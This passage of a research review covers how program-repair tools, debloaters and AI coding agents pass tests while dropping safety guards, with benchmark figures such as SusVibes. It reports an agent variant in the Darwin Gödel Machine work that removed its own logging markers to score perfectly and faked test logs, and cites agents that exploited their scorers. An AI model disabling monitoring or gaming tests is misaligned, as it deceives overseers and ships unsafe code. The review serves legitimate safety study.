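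These findings conflict with an earlier report by GenProg's developers, Le Goues and colleagues. They had tested repaired programs with typical workloads, random inputs and variations of the original attack, and concluded that the repairs kept the required functionality. They called their results preliminary, and most of the bugs in the 2015 audit came from a later benchmark. But Qi and colleagues also examined 11 bugs from two earlier GenProg papers. The patches for 9 of the 11 were incorrect, and the patches for 9 of the 11 only deleted functionality.

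### Kali, a tool that can only delete

Since most plausible patches were deletions, Qi and colleagues built a repair tool called Kali that only removes functionality. It ranks the program's statements by how likely they are to be involved in the bug and takes the top 500. It then tries three kinds of edit: forcing an `if` condition to be always true or always false, inserting a `return`, and removing a statement. This gives fewer than 1,700 candidates per bug, while the earlier tools appear to have had tens of thousands. Kali usually found a patch within an hour.

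Kali produced plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs, as many as AE and more than GenProg (18). It produced correct patches for three, at least as many as any other tool. Qi and colleagues ran Kali with corrected test scripts, so its success did not depend on scripts that ignored the output.

For about a quarter of the bugs, a tool that can't add code produced a patch that passed the whole test suite. Those tests passed whether the feature was repaired or missing. Qi and colleagues argue that such suites may be good enough for human developers, who understand the program's purpose and want to fix it, but a search tool has only the test results to guide it.

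Qi and colleagues expected Kali's deletions to work less often when tests covered the faulty feature more thoroughly. They suggested using its patches as clues rather than fixes, because many changed the same line or function that the developers later changed.

### Overfitting to the tests

A patch overfits if it passes the tests a tool used to build it but breaks behaviour those tests do not check. For example, it might remove a guard that those tests never trigger. Researchers measure overfitting by running the finished patch on a second set of tests withheld from the tool.

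For *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs that students had written for an introductory course. Each program had one set of tests written by the instructor and another that the researchers had generated, mostly automatically, to cover every branch of a model solution. In the main experiment, GenProg and RSRepair tried to repair 778 versions using the instructor's tests, and the researchers then ran the generated tests on the resulting programs.

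Each tool patched nearly 60% of the programs, but its median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. If a program passed most of its tests before the repair, the patch was at least as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did about as well as the students.

Results on student exercises of about 20 lines don't reliably predict results on real software, so Motwani, Soto and colleagues, in *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, ran four repair tools on 357 bugs from five open-source Java projects. Together, the tools found patches for 106 of the bugs. For 71 of these, the researchers could build a thorough second test suite, using the developers' fixed version to determine the right outputs.

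The share of patches that passed the whole second suite ranged from 13.8% for the tool Par to 46.1% for the newer SimFix, with GenProg at about 24%. The average patched program passed about 96% of the tests, while the buggy originals passed 98.3%. Among the 137 patches that were a tool's best for a given bug, 39 (28%) broke more tests than they fixed, and another 50 made no improvement.

The two studies reached different conclusions about whether better coverage helps. Smith and colleagues found that patches were better when the tools had more of the instructor's tests. Motwani and colleagues measured coverage directly and found almost no effect on patch quality, and the small effect was negative for most tools. One possible explanation is that coverage does not measure what the assertions check.

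Neither study sorted the patches by what they removed. Both show that patches which pass the tests often break something else, but not how often patches remove guards. Durieux, Martinez and colleagues (2015) did include Kali in a smaller study, *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs*. They wrote Java versions of GenProg and Kali, then ran both, along with a third tool, Nopol, on 224 bugs. The tools produced 59 patches, and the researchers checked 42 by hand. They judged 8 correct and 26 incorrect, and could not decide on the other 8 without more knowledge of the programs. Kali, which in this version could only remove statements, found patches for 9 bugs.

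### Why tests accepted the deletions

A code-removal patch only deletes code or causes the program to skip it. In *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020) investigated why such patches pass. They ran jKali, a Java version of Kali, on failed builds from open-source projects. A build is an automatic run that compiles a project and tests it, usually after a developer submits a change. They kept 1,918 builds in which exactly one test failed or crashed.

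jKali found a patch for 52 of the builds, or 2.7%, far below Kali's 26% on the C benchmark. Ginelli and colleagues suggest that the earlier benchmarks were small and selective, and so made code-removal patches look more common than they are. Their lower figure means that deleting code seldom makes a failing test pass. It does not mean that tests usually detect deletions, because most surviving deletions have no effect on any test result and so would not repair a failing build.

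They then classified the 52 builds by the reason that the patch had passed:

| Reason | Builds |
|---|---|
| The tests checked too little | 24 |
| A flaky test happened to pass | 11 |
| The test itself was wrong | 9 |
| The failing assertion no longer ran | 6 |
| The patch was correct | 2 |

In one of the 24 builds with weak tests, a test sent a web request and checked only the status code of the reply. jKali deleted the line that added the request's headers, and the test passed because the reply had the expected status code. An assertion on the headers would have caught the deletion.

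A flaky test can pass or fail on the same code, for example because of timing. If it fails before a patch and passes afterwards, the repair tool counts the patch as a fix. In one such build, jKali replaced the condition `callback != null` with `true`, which disabled a guard that checks that an object exists. The failing test never executed that code and had failed only because of a timeout. Ginelli and colleagues recommend running the failing test several times before accepting a patch.

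When a test is wrong, a tool may have to damage the program to make it pass. One test used the program's own equality method to compare a vehicle report with an expected report that gave the wrong speed. jKali deleted the line in that method that returns `false` when two reports differ, so the mismatched reports counted as equal and the test passed.

In another build, a developer had added code to trim a command's output but had not updated the test. jKali deleted the new code. It would presumably also delete a new guard if an old test still required the program to accept the unsafe input.

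In six builds, the test passed because the deletion stopped the assertion from running. For example, one test crashed while checking the `priority` field of a data object, a check it ran only if the field existed. jKali deleted the line that adds the field, so the test skipped the check and passed. Researchers exposed the same weakness in Amazon's `prepareSocket` test by deleting the code on purpose. jKali found this one automatically, because a test that skips a failing assertion counts as passing.

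### When removal was the right fix

Sometimes the right fix is to delete the faulty code. In the 2015 audit, all three tools and Kali correctly fixed a bug in a PHP function that compares parts of two strings. The developers had fixed it by deleting an `if` statement, and the generated patches had the same effect. The same was true of a bug in Python. Of the 12 correct patches in the audit, 11 only deleted code, though all 11 were for these two bugs.

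One of the two correct patches in Ginelli and colleagues' study was for pac4j, a Java security library. jKali's patch made a method return nothing in every case. The developers instead deleted the method, which had the same effect because the program then used an inherited version.

Developers themselves removed code or reverted an earlier change in 6 of the 52 builds. In 19 builds, they corrected the test or its data and left the program alone. In the 14 cases where a developer's fix to the program could be compared with jKali's patch, the two changed some of the same lines in only 4. Code-removal patches are therefore a weaker guide to a bug's location than Qi and colleagues had suggested.

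A rule against deletions would therefore block some correct repairs. It would also be hard to apply by looking only at the code. Kali's patches for PHP and libtiff both disable an `if` statement and pass every test, but the PHP patch is a correct fix, while the libtiff patch opens a security hole. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the program still depends on the disabled code. That information could come from a test that triggers the guard, a specification, or a developer who knows why the guard is there.

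## What do tools that make programs faster, smaller or higher-scoring remove?

A repair tool may delete a guard that makes a test fail. An optimisation tool starts from a working program and searches for a faster or smaller version, so it can improve its result by deleting even guards that make no test fail. Every check takes time to run and space to store, and removing one that no test depends on leaves the test results unchanged.

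### The pressure to delete

Suppose a tool wants to reduce some cost $c$, such as running time or file size. It looks for the program $P'$ that solves

$$\min_{P'}\ c(P') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \forall t \in T:\ P' \text{ passes } t.$$

If a guard makes a program slower or larger and no test detects its deletion, the program without it still passes every test and ranks higher. A perfect optimiser would therefore remove every such guard. Real tools explore only a tiny share of the possible programs and stop far short of the optimum, but they favour the same deletions.

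In the infusion pump's code, `min(requested, 50)` needs one more comparison than `requested`. Both versions pass the tests that request 5, 10 and 20 units. A repair tool would leave the line alone, since no test fails, but a tool that minimises the number of instructions would select the version without the cap. A tool that measures seconds might not detect the difference, because one comparison takes far less time than the usual variation between runs. Tools are therefore most likely to remove a guard when they score size or instruction counts, or when the guard is in a loop that runs millions of times.

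Optimisation tools also try many edits, which gives rare mistakes many chances to occur. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each trial independently has a 0.5% chance of producing an unsafe edit that passes every test. The chance that 500 trials produce at least one is

$$1 - 0.995^{500} \approx 0.92.$$

This is the chance that the search finds such an edit, but the tool may not keep it. If 20% of trials pass the tests and the tool picks one of those at random, its choice is unsafe about 2.5% of the time. If it picks the fastest, and every unsafe version is faster than every safe one, its choice is unsafe 92% of the time. Real searches probably fall between these extremes. Their trials are also not independent, because many tools build new candidates from the best earlier ones. An edit that saves time by removing a guard can spread to many later candidates.

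### Genetic improvement

Genetic improvement is a search of this kind. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (Yuan and Banzhaf, 2022) describes a version simple enough to follow by hand. It represents a program as a tree, in which each function sits above its inputs. A patch is a list of edits to the tree. Each edit picks a random node and either replaces it, inserts a new function above it, or deletes it and moves one of its inputs into its place.

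The tool generates many patches, scores the resulting programs and builds further patches from the best ones. When it finds a better program, it uses that program as the new starting point. When no patch helps, it makes some random changes and continues from there.

The score comes from a fitness function. Yuan and Banzhaf use a set of $n$ example inputs $I_i$ with expected outputs $O_i$:

$$\text{fitness}(p) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sim}(O_i,\, p(I_i)),$$

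where sim is 1 if the program's output matches the expected one and 0 if it does not. (For text, they give partial credit for similar outputs.) If two programs have the same fitness, the smaller one wins.

The pump's `min(requested, 50)` is a tree with three points: `min`, `requested` and `50`. Deleting `min` leaves either `50`, which gives every patient 50 units and fails all three tests, or `requested`, which removes the cap and passes all three. The capped and uncapped versions both have a fitness of 1, but the uncapped one is preferred because it has only one point. If all the random choices are equally likely, 1 edit in 18 deletes `min` and leaves `requested`.

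Yuan and Banzhaf used their method to build small list- and text-processing programs, so their results are not evidence about guards in real software. Researchers have also applied genetic improvement to real programs. In one case that Yuan and Banzhaf cite, it produced a version of Bowtie2, a DNA sequencing system, that ran 70 times faster on average. When the goal is speed, the fitness function measures running time and the tests mainly filter out broken versions.

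Alshahwan and colleagues propose a form of genetic improvement in which a language model writes the candidates and a series of filters discards the bad ones. The filters include regression tests, which check that the program still behaves as it did before, and new tests generated to cover the model's code. But if the model has removed a guard, the generated tests can cover 100% of the new code because the missing lines don't count towards coverage.

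*The State and Future of Genetic Improvement* (Langdon, Ding and colleagues, 2019) reports a workshop discussion in which some participants argued that there can never be enough tests to define what a program will do in all circumstances. They asked whether tests could be treated as samples of a program's behaviour and, if so, how the program should behave between the samples. The paper also reports a suggestion to use mutation testing to find gaps in a test suite and then generate tests to fill them.

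None of these three works measures how often genetic improvement removes guards. Tools designed solely to delete code provide more direct evidence.

### Software debloating

Debloating tools remove code that a program's users do not need, to make the program smaller or to leave attackers less to exploit. *Sok* (Alhanahnah, Boshmaf and Gehani, 2024) surveys 48 publications on debloating. Typically, a developer supplies the program and a description of how people will use it, and the tool identifies the code this use requires and removes the rest. The description can be a set of test cases or a configuration, such as a set of command-line options.

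A tool that relies on test cases can work much like a deletion experiment. Chisel, for example, repeatedly deletes some source code, compiles the rest and runs the tests. It searches for deletions that leave the tests passing, whereas the researchers in deletion experiments treated such deletions as signs of possible gaps in the tests.

Developers of these tools often cite the known vulnerabilities their tools have removed. Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023), in *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, consider this measure misleading, partly because the developers of a rival tool, RAZOR, had shown that Chisel also brought back old vulnerabilities. GenProg and similar repair tools also brought back old vulnerabilities in libtiff.

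Brown and colleagues tried 10 tools on 20 C and C++ programs, which ranged from small command-line utilities to the web server nginx. Of the 200 combinations, 90 produced a program that passed a performance test of the functions it was supposed to keep. They then ran each of these programs and its original on the same automatically varied inputs for up to 12 hours and compared the outputs. They found errors or crashes in 25 of the 90. Another 39 still had features that the tool should have removed. That left 26 sound and robust programs, or 13% of the attempts.

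Many attempts failed because the tool removed too little or produced no working program, so the 13% does not measure how often tools remove guards. The 25 faulty programs are more relevant because they had already passed one set of tests, but Brown and colleagues do not report how many had lost a guard. They built two of the ten tools, though neither produced any of the 26 successes.

Of the 26 successes, 20 came from two tools that remove only library functions the program can never call. The other six came from tools that remove features some users might want. Deletion seems much safer when a tool can establish that nothing uses the code than when it has to choose which features to keep.

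### What the debloating tools deleted

Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, examined the deleted code itself. They chose one use for each of 11 programs, such as running `rm` to delete files and folders. Two of the researchers independently trimmed every program by hand, keeping the code for that use and the error handling that supports it. Their versions agreed closely, averaging 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

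The researchers then compared these versions with the output of seven tools. They also inspected the output of an eighth, RAZOR, but did not calculate rates for it because it edits compiled programs that are hard to match to source code.

| Tool | How it chooses what to keep | Needed code removed | Unneeded code kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blade | Deletes code and reruns tests | 71% of lines | 9% of lines |
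| Chisel | Deletes code and reruns tests | 73% of lines | 10% of lines |
| Cov | Records which code the tests execute | 55% of lines | 24% of lines |
| CovA | As Cov, plus static analysis | 29% of lines | 57% of lines |
| LMCAS | Static analysis | 5% of functions | 85% of functions |
| Trimmer | Static analysis | 6% of functions | 66% of functions |
| OCCAM | Static analysis | 0% of functions | 80% of functions |

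These are averages over the programs that each tool could process. Static analysis means examining code without running it. The tools that relied on tests alone removed more than half of the code they should have kept. In the worst case, Blade removed 94% of such code from the text editor `sed`.

Cov removed less than Blade and Chisel, probably because it keeps most code that the tests execute. Blade and Chisel try removing a line and check only whether a test fails, so they can also delete pseudo-tested code.

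The percentages do not separate guards from other code. They also depend on the researchers' decision to count error handling as needed, which a user who only wanted the smallest program might dispute. The individual deletions are more informative because Bilal and colleagues traced how each one affected the program.

Some of the deleted code handled failures in the operating system. In `mkdir`, which creates directories, Cov removed the code that reports an error when the system can't create one. A test can reach that code only if it makes the system call fail, for example by simulating a disk fault, and the existing test suites did not do this. They vary only the user's input and not the environment, so even a large collection of inputs would not reveal the deletion.

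Other error handling responds to bad input, which is easier to test. The program `uniq`, which filters out repeated lines, normally prints a usage message and stops if the user supplies too many arguments. Blade and Chisel removed this check, so the program continued into code it should not have reached and looped forever. RAZOR also removed the check, but its version stops when it reaches deleted code, which is safer.

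Blade also removed locking from `sort`, which can divide its work among threads that run at the same time and share a queue of tasks. The deleted locks prevented two threads from changing the queue at once. Without them, the threads can corrupt the queue or wait for each other forever, but only if their timing coincides. A test can run the code many times and pass every time.

Chisel removed checks from `rm` that stop it when its record of the files is invalid, so `rm` could keep deleting when it should have stopped. Chisel also removed the code that sets `rm`'s initial options, including whether to ask the user before deleting a file.

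Blade removed the code in `rm` that skips the directory entries `.` and `..`. Every directory contains these entries, which stand for the directory itself and the one above it, and `rm` normally skips them so that it doesn't loop endlessly. While Blade was running the tests, the altered program deleted the `/bin` directory of its container (the isolated environment it was running in), and the debloating process crashed.

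Bilal and colleagues use this case to argue that a removal can pass every test and still be catastrophic. Their general point is right, but here the process crashed before testing finished. The case is better evidence that just trying a deletion can cause harm, so a tool should run its candidates where they can't reach anything valuable.

### How much safer is static analysis?

The three static tools in the table do not need test cases. They take the intended command line as fixed, work out which code it can't reach, and remove that code. They usually avoided the failures described above, but they kept at least two-thirds of the functions that the chosen use did not need.

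These tools' low removal rates may make them look safer than they are. Bilal and colleagues counted only whole functions for these tools, so a guard deleted from inside a function that was kept would not affect the figure. They also looked for such problems by hand and found few. But when Brown and colleagues ran the programs, they found faults in the output of all but two of the tools they tested. The tools with faulty output included versions of LMCAS, Trimmer and OCCAM.

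Removing too little can also make a program dangerous. CovA trimmed the compression program `gzip` so that it would only decompress files, but left in the instruction that deletes the original file after compression. If a user asked the trimmed program to compress a file, it deleted the original without creating a compressed copy.

### Language models as optimisers

GenProg and Chisel delete code mechanically, one piece at a time. Language models can rewrite whole functions, so a guard can disappear even though no single edit removes it.

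*SysLLMatic* (Peng, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses language models to make programs faster and reduce their use of memory and energy. It first measures which parts of a program take the most time. One model then recommends changes from a catalogue of 43 optimisation patterns, another rewrites the code, and a third criticises the result so that the second can revise it. The tool counts the new version as correct if it compiles and passes the available tests.

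The researchers then reviewed every version that had passed and found two incorrect optimisations. In the first, a small C++ program had lost its core function. It was one of 145 from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. The second was in PMD, a large program that looks for problems in Java code. After optimisation, PMD gave the wrong output for 2 of the 601 files it analysed.

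Two cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate, and Peng and colleagues do not describe either as a lost guard. The tests missed the PMD error even though they executed 76% of the lines in the classes that the tool had changed. The tool produced only one final version of each program, so it had far fewer chances to find unsafe shortcuts than a tool that generates hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest.

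Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) point out in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* that most language-model optimisers judge success by a test suite, which is only a partial specification. They cite work in which coding agents exploited the software that scored them, or replaced a complete search with an approximation that returned wrong answers in the right format.

They themselves use such optimisers only when another program can check every answer. They had a coding agent write fast solvers for 189 families of logic problems. In each problem, the solver must determine whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a formula. A separate checker confirms each answer, so nobody has to trust the solver. On average, the solvers were 12 times as fast as the best of four past competition winners for each family, but only 5 times as fast once checking time was included.

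Checking answers works well for logic problems because the user needs only the answer from the program. The same check would not reveal a missing lock on a run where the threads did not interfere with each other, or a missing access check when the user had permission.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In all these cases, deleting the code did not change the test results. A tool can also remove code because it lowers the tool's score. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe an example in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system keeps a collection of coding agents. It repeatedly picks one, has it modify its own code, and scores the new version on programming tasks. In the main experiment, this raised the success rate on the SWE-bench benchmark from 20% to 50%.

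The researchers noticed that the agent sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it had not. For example, it could write a fake log of a passing test run. In a separate experiment, they asked the system to fix this problem and scored each variant on how well it avoided such false claims. The scoring function relied on markers in the agent's logs that indicated tool use.

One variant got a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The scoring function could no longer detect the false claims, but the underlying problem remained. The researchers discovered this only when they inspected the variant's changes.

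The markers were a form of monitoring, so this is a clear case of an automated tool removing safety-relevant code and getting a better result for it. But it is a single variant from a side experiment in which the score depended directly on the code the agent could edit. It can't show how often coding agents remove safety checks during ordinary programming work.

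## How often do AI agents' test-passing changes fail a separate safety test?

The Darwin Gödel Machine variant that removed its own monitoring was a single case. To measure how often coding agents produce unsafe changes that pass the usual tests, researchers give agents many tasks and run two test suites on each solution. Functional tests check whether the agent has done the task, and security tests, which the agent never sees, check whether the result is safe. A project that relied on functional tests alone would accept any unsafe solution that passed the first suite and failed the second.

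### The SusVibes benchmark

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind called SusVibes. "Vibe coding" means describing a program to an AI system in ordinary language and accepting its code with little review. The researchers narrowed about 20,000 public records of vulnerability fixes down to 200 tasks in open-source Python projects. After five software engineers checked the security tests, 186 tasks remained.

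They built each task in four steps:

1. They found the change in which developers fixed a vulnerability, and returned the project to its state just before that fix.
2. An AI agent deleted the whole feature that contained the vulnerability.
3. Another agent wrote a request for the missing feature without mentioning security.
4. The tests that the developers had added with their fix became the security tests, and the feature's existing tests became the functional tests.

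The researchers then ran both suites on three versions of the project, and kept the task only if the results were as follows:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
| Historical version with the vulnerability | Pass | Fail |
| Historical version with the fix | Pass | Pass |

For the infusion pump, the vulnerable version would be the one without the 50-unit cap. The functional tests would request 5, 10 and 20 units, and the security test would request 80. The agent would receive a program with no dosing function and a request to write one.

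SusVibes measures missing or inadequate guards, not removed ones, because the agent starts from code that never contained the fix and so has no working guard to delete.

In one task, the agent had to write the function that Wagtail, a system for editing websites, uses to turn an editor's link into a web page link. The developers' version accepts only addresses of known safe types, because some types of address make the reader's browser run code. The agent's version handled ordinary links correctly but copied any address into the page without checking its type.

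In another task, the agent rebuilt the part of a web library that keeps users logged in. Its code stored each session's start time and maximum age but never checked whether the session had exceeded that age. Sessions therefore never expired, so a stolen one would stay valid indefinitely. Functional tests that use only safe links and recent sessions can't detect either flaw.

### Results by agent

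Of the model and agent combinations that Zhao and colleagues tested, Claude 4 Sonnet running in SWE-Agent solved the most tasks. SWE-Agent is software that lets a model browse files, edit them and run commands. This combination passed the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks and both the functional and security tests on 11.8%, so 79% of its working solutions failed the security tests.

Newer models do better. Endor Labs, a company that sells software security tools, runs commercial agents on its own version of the benchmark. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) gives the company's September results for four models, and *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* (Endor Labs) adds a fifth from November. The table compares them with SWE-Agent's result. Its last column is calculated from the two before it.

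| Agent software and model | Passed functional tests | Passed both suites | Working solutions that failed security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 43% |

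Fable 5.2's 43% may not be directly comparable with the other figures. The tasks come from public projects, so a model may have seen the real fix during training. Endor Labs removes solutions that show signs of this, such as long comments that match the real fix word for word (*Claude Fable 5 Take Two*). It removed 63 solutions for Fable 5.2, compared with 38 for Opus 5, 17 for Fable 5.1, one for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-6 Astra. If a removed solution counts as a failure, the removals explain much of Fable 5.2's low functional rate, and its 43% covers a different selection of tasks from the other figures.

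Small differences between agents' scores mean little. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* recommends allowing for an error of 2 to 3 percentage points, based on ten repeated runs of 20 tasks. The software a model runs in can change its score by more than that. Fable 5 passed both test suites on 19.0% of tasks in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor.

The scoring has also changed. *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (Compagna, 2026) reported a secure rate of 23.5% for that model in July, but by September the figure had become 20.1%. Endor Labs' *Recall, Not Reasoning* describes an earlier revision, made after the company found scoring errors and cases of recalled fixes that its checks had missed.

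None of these problems is large enough to close the gap between the two suites. An earlier table, Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, also shows that the functional rate is a poor predictor of safety. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both running in Cursor, tied for the highest functional rate at 84.9%, but GPT-5.5 passed both suites on 24.0% of tasks and Opus 4.6 on 11.2%.

The agents failed even though Zhao and colleagues' prompts included a general reminder to follow good security practice. When the researchers also named the type of weakness each task tested for, the secure rate of SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When they had the agent identify the likely weaknesses itself, the secure rate was 14.5%, but the functional rate fell from 57.0% to 50.0%.

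### What the secure rate can't measure

Zhao and colleagues conclude that users who accept a solution because it passes functional tests will introduce a vulnerability about 80% of the time. That figure applies only to tasks like those in SusVibes. The researchers required the historical vulnerable version to pass each task's functional tests, so they discarded any case in which those tests would have caught the flaw. SusVibes therefore shows how often agents write unsafe code when the functional tests are known to miss the historical flaw, but not how common such tests are.

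The rule also selects only tasks in which the developers' original code fails the security tests, so the benchmark can't show that agents are less careful than people. To make that comparison fairer, Chen, Huang and colleagues designed the 105 C and C++ tasks in *SecureVibeBench* to recreate the situations in which human developers first introduced vulnerabilities.

Each task has an average of 3.5 security tests, which check for only one historical vulnerability. The deleted feature may have contained other guards, and an agent that leaves those out can still get credit for a secure solution.

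Security tests can also be too strict. The engineers who reviewed them judged that 6.5% depended on details of the developers' own fix, so a different but equally safe solution could fail. Zhao and colleagues had these tests rewritten before settling on the 186 tasks. Endor Labs excludes tasks with overly strict tests from its scores.

### Silent failures in vulnerability repair

Security tests take a lot of work to write, so some researchers look for unsafe code in other ways. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied "silent failures", which are patches that pass the functional checks but still contain a vulnerability. They gave seven agent systems 150 security tasks in Python and obtained 1,030 usable runs. Each task required the agent either to write a secure version of insecure code or to repair a known vulnerability from a real project.

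Each patch went through four levels of checking:

- **Level 0:** the code has no syntax errors.
- **Level 1:** it passes the available functional checks, including any tests that come with the task.
- **Level 2:** Bandit, a program that scans Python code for known unsafe patterns, reports no high-severity problem.
- **Level 3:** a formula that estimates how easily an attacker could exploit the code gives a score below 15.

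A patch that passed levels 0 and 1 but failed level 2 or 3 became a candidate. A failure at either of the last two levels is only a warning, because neither involves an attack on the program. The level 3 formula adds points for suspicious patterns in the code and subtracts a few for safeguards. For example, a patch gets 4 points for reading data from a web request and 10 for running a system command. The formula multiplies the 10 by 1.5 because the two appear together, and by 1.3 if unsafe commands are the weakness that the task is about. It then subtracts 2 points for each kind of safeguard, up to five. A patch with four kinds of safeguard would score

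$$4 + 10 \times 1.5 \times 1.3 - 2 \times 4 = 15.5,$$

which still makes it a candidate, even if the safeguards work perfectly. The opposite error is also likely. A missing permission check may leave no suspicious pattern, so both levels could miss it.

The first author therefore read every candidate, and a second researcher independently reviewed a subset. They confirmed 170 silent failures, or 17% of all runs. The share among patches that passed the functional checks must be at least as high, since some runs failed those checks. "Confirmed" means a reviewer judged the code vulnerable, which is stronger evidence than a scanner's warning but weaker than a working attack.

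Bai and colleagues sorted the 170 cases into three groups:

| Group | What the agent did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Left out a protection that the task required | 82 |
| Introduction | Added a new vulnerability | 52 |
| Inadequacy | Added a protection that did not fully work | 36 |

In one task, a program built a system command from a user's input. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the unsafe command. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

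The 52 runs in which the agent introduced a weakness, 5% of the total, are the closest to a removed guard. But the category doesn't distinguish between deleting a guard and adding an unsafe operation, so the number of removed guards could be much smaller. In most of the other cases, the weakness was probably in the original code and the agent failed to fix it.

These rates are a poor guide to current agents because all seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In some of the systems, one copy of the model reviewed another's work, and in the confirmed cases that review did not stop the vulnerable patch. This finding may be more general, because a reviewer built on the same model as the author may well share its mistakes.

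### Patches for six real vulnerabilities

In 2026, the security software company 1Password tested stronger models on harder problems. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Chrome browser and the Linux kernel. All six became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

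The researchers varied the model's instructions and working conditions. In some runs it had one attempt, in others it could check its patch and try again, and in others it could explore freely. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the vulnerability and did not wrongly change the program's behaviour.

Both models had a low success rate across these conditions. They often fixed some of the vulnerable paths through the code and left others open. They also added fragile guards that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. In the pump, a similar mistake would be to cap doses entered on the keypad but not those sent over the hospital network. Even a security test can miss this kind of mistake if it checks only one route to the harm, such as entering 80 on the keypad.

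Six vulnerabilities are too few to estimate how often models fail in general, and Mierczuk and colleagues deliberately chose ones whose real fixes were complicated. The models also did most of the grading. The model that wrote each patch and the other model both graded it, and the researchers averaged the two grades. Human reviewers looked at disagreements, but an error that both models made could go unnoticed. 1Password also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security products.

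### The wider gap between passing and correct

Researchers have also checked agents' patches for ordinary bugs. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) audited three agents and found that nearly 8% of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified failed the projects' full test suites. The benchmark had accepted these patches because it runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue.

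The auditors then looked for errors that the developers' tests could not detect. They had a language model compare each patch with the developers' fix and write tests that would pass on one and fail on the other. These tests showed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches. An issue can have more than one good solution, so a difference is not necessarily an error. The auditors examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% definitely wrong. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect, and that the benchmark overstated the agents' success rates by about 6 percentage points.

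The estimate covers every kind of error in three agents that are now old. It is far below the failure rates in SusVibes, as expected, because every SusVibes task involves a vulnerability that functional tests miss, while most SWE-bench issues have nothing to do with security.

One of the incorrect patches disabled a guard in SymPy, a mathematics library. The guard blocks the creation of points with imaginary coordinates, but when a certain setting was off, it wrongly blocked ordinary points too. The developers corrected the guard's condition. The agent instead made the guard run only when the setting was on, so the library accepted imaginary coordinates when the setting was off. The benchmark's tests passed because none of them checked an invalid point with the setting off.

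GenProg and similar tools did much the same to libtiff's overly strict guard. The SymPy guard protects the validity of a calculation, so losing it is less dangerous than losing libtiff's, but the same edit to an access check could let an attacker in.

There is little evidence on how well tests detect the loss of a real security fix. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) ran projects' own test suites on 14 patches aimed at undoing known security fixes. Seven clearly failed, three added failures within the number the project tolerates, and four caused no new failures. Fourteen patches are too few for a reliable rate. Developers sometimes add tests when they fix a vulnerability, as SusVibes requires, so these fixes may also be better tested than most guards.

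### Models tend to avoid deleting code

GenProg's plausible patches were mostly deletions. Language models seem to have the opposite tendency. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, compared the patches of five leading models on SWE-bench Verified with the developers' own fixes. For each task they calculated

$$\text{deletion recall} = \frac{\text{developers' deletions that the model also made}}{\text{all of the developers' deletions}}.$$

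On 197 tasks that all five models solved, average recall ranged from 65.2% to 71.7%. The models edited the right file for more than 92% of the lines that developers had deleted, but removed the exact line in at most 52% of cases.

In 29.0% of the patches that passed, the model kept the code that the developers had removed, and it added a condition or a detour around that code. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this pattern "Guard-and-Go", where "guard" means any added condition, not only a safety check. They used a language model to classify the patches, so the figure is approximate.

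A patch that keeps code the developer deleted may work just as well. To see whether tests would notice the difference, the researchers chose 34 tasks in which deletion was a large part of the fix, and added a check to each that fails if a particular piece of the old code is still there. Four newer models made 136 attempts, of which 86 passed the original tests, but only 57 of those also passed the new check. The other 29 passed the original tests with the old code still in place. Tests that pass with or without a piece of code can't detect its removal or a failure to remove it.

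The researchers also collected 200 real deletion-only edits and asked 12 models to reproduce them. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 79% and the worst on 18%. Most models failed mainly by deleting too little.

### What this implies for guards

Suppose that a share $d$ of an agent's changes remove or disable a working guard, and that the tests miss a share $m$ of those losses. The share of changes that lose a guard unnoticed is then

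$$d \times m.$$

Deletion experiments estimate $m$. In Hill's verifier, for example, the tests originally missed 67% of the deleted refusals. No study has measured $d$ for coding agents. If agents are reluctant to delete code in general, they probably delete guards less often than GenProg or Chisel did, which would make $d$ smaller.

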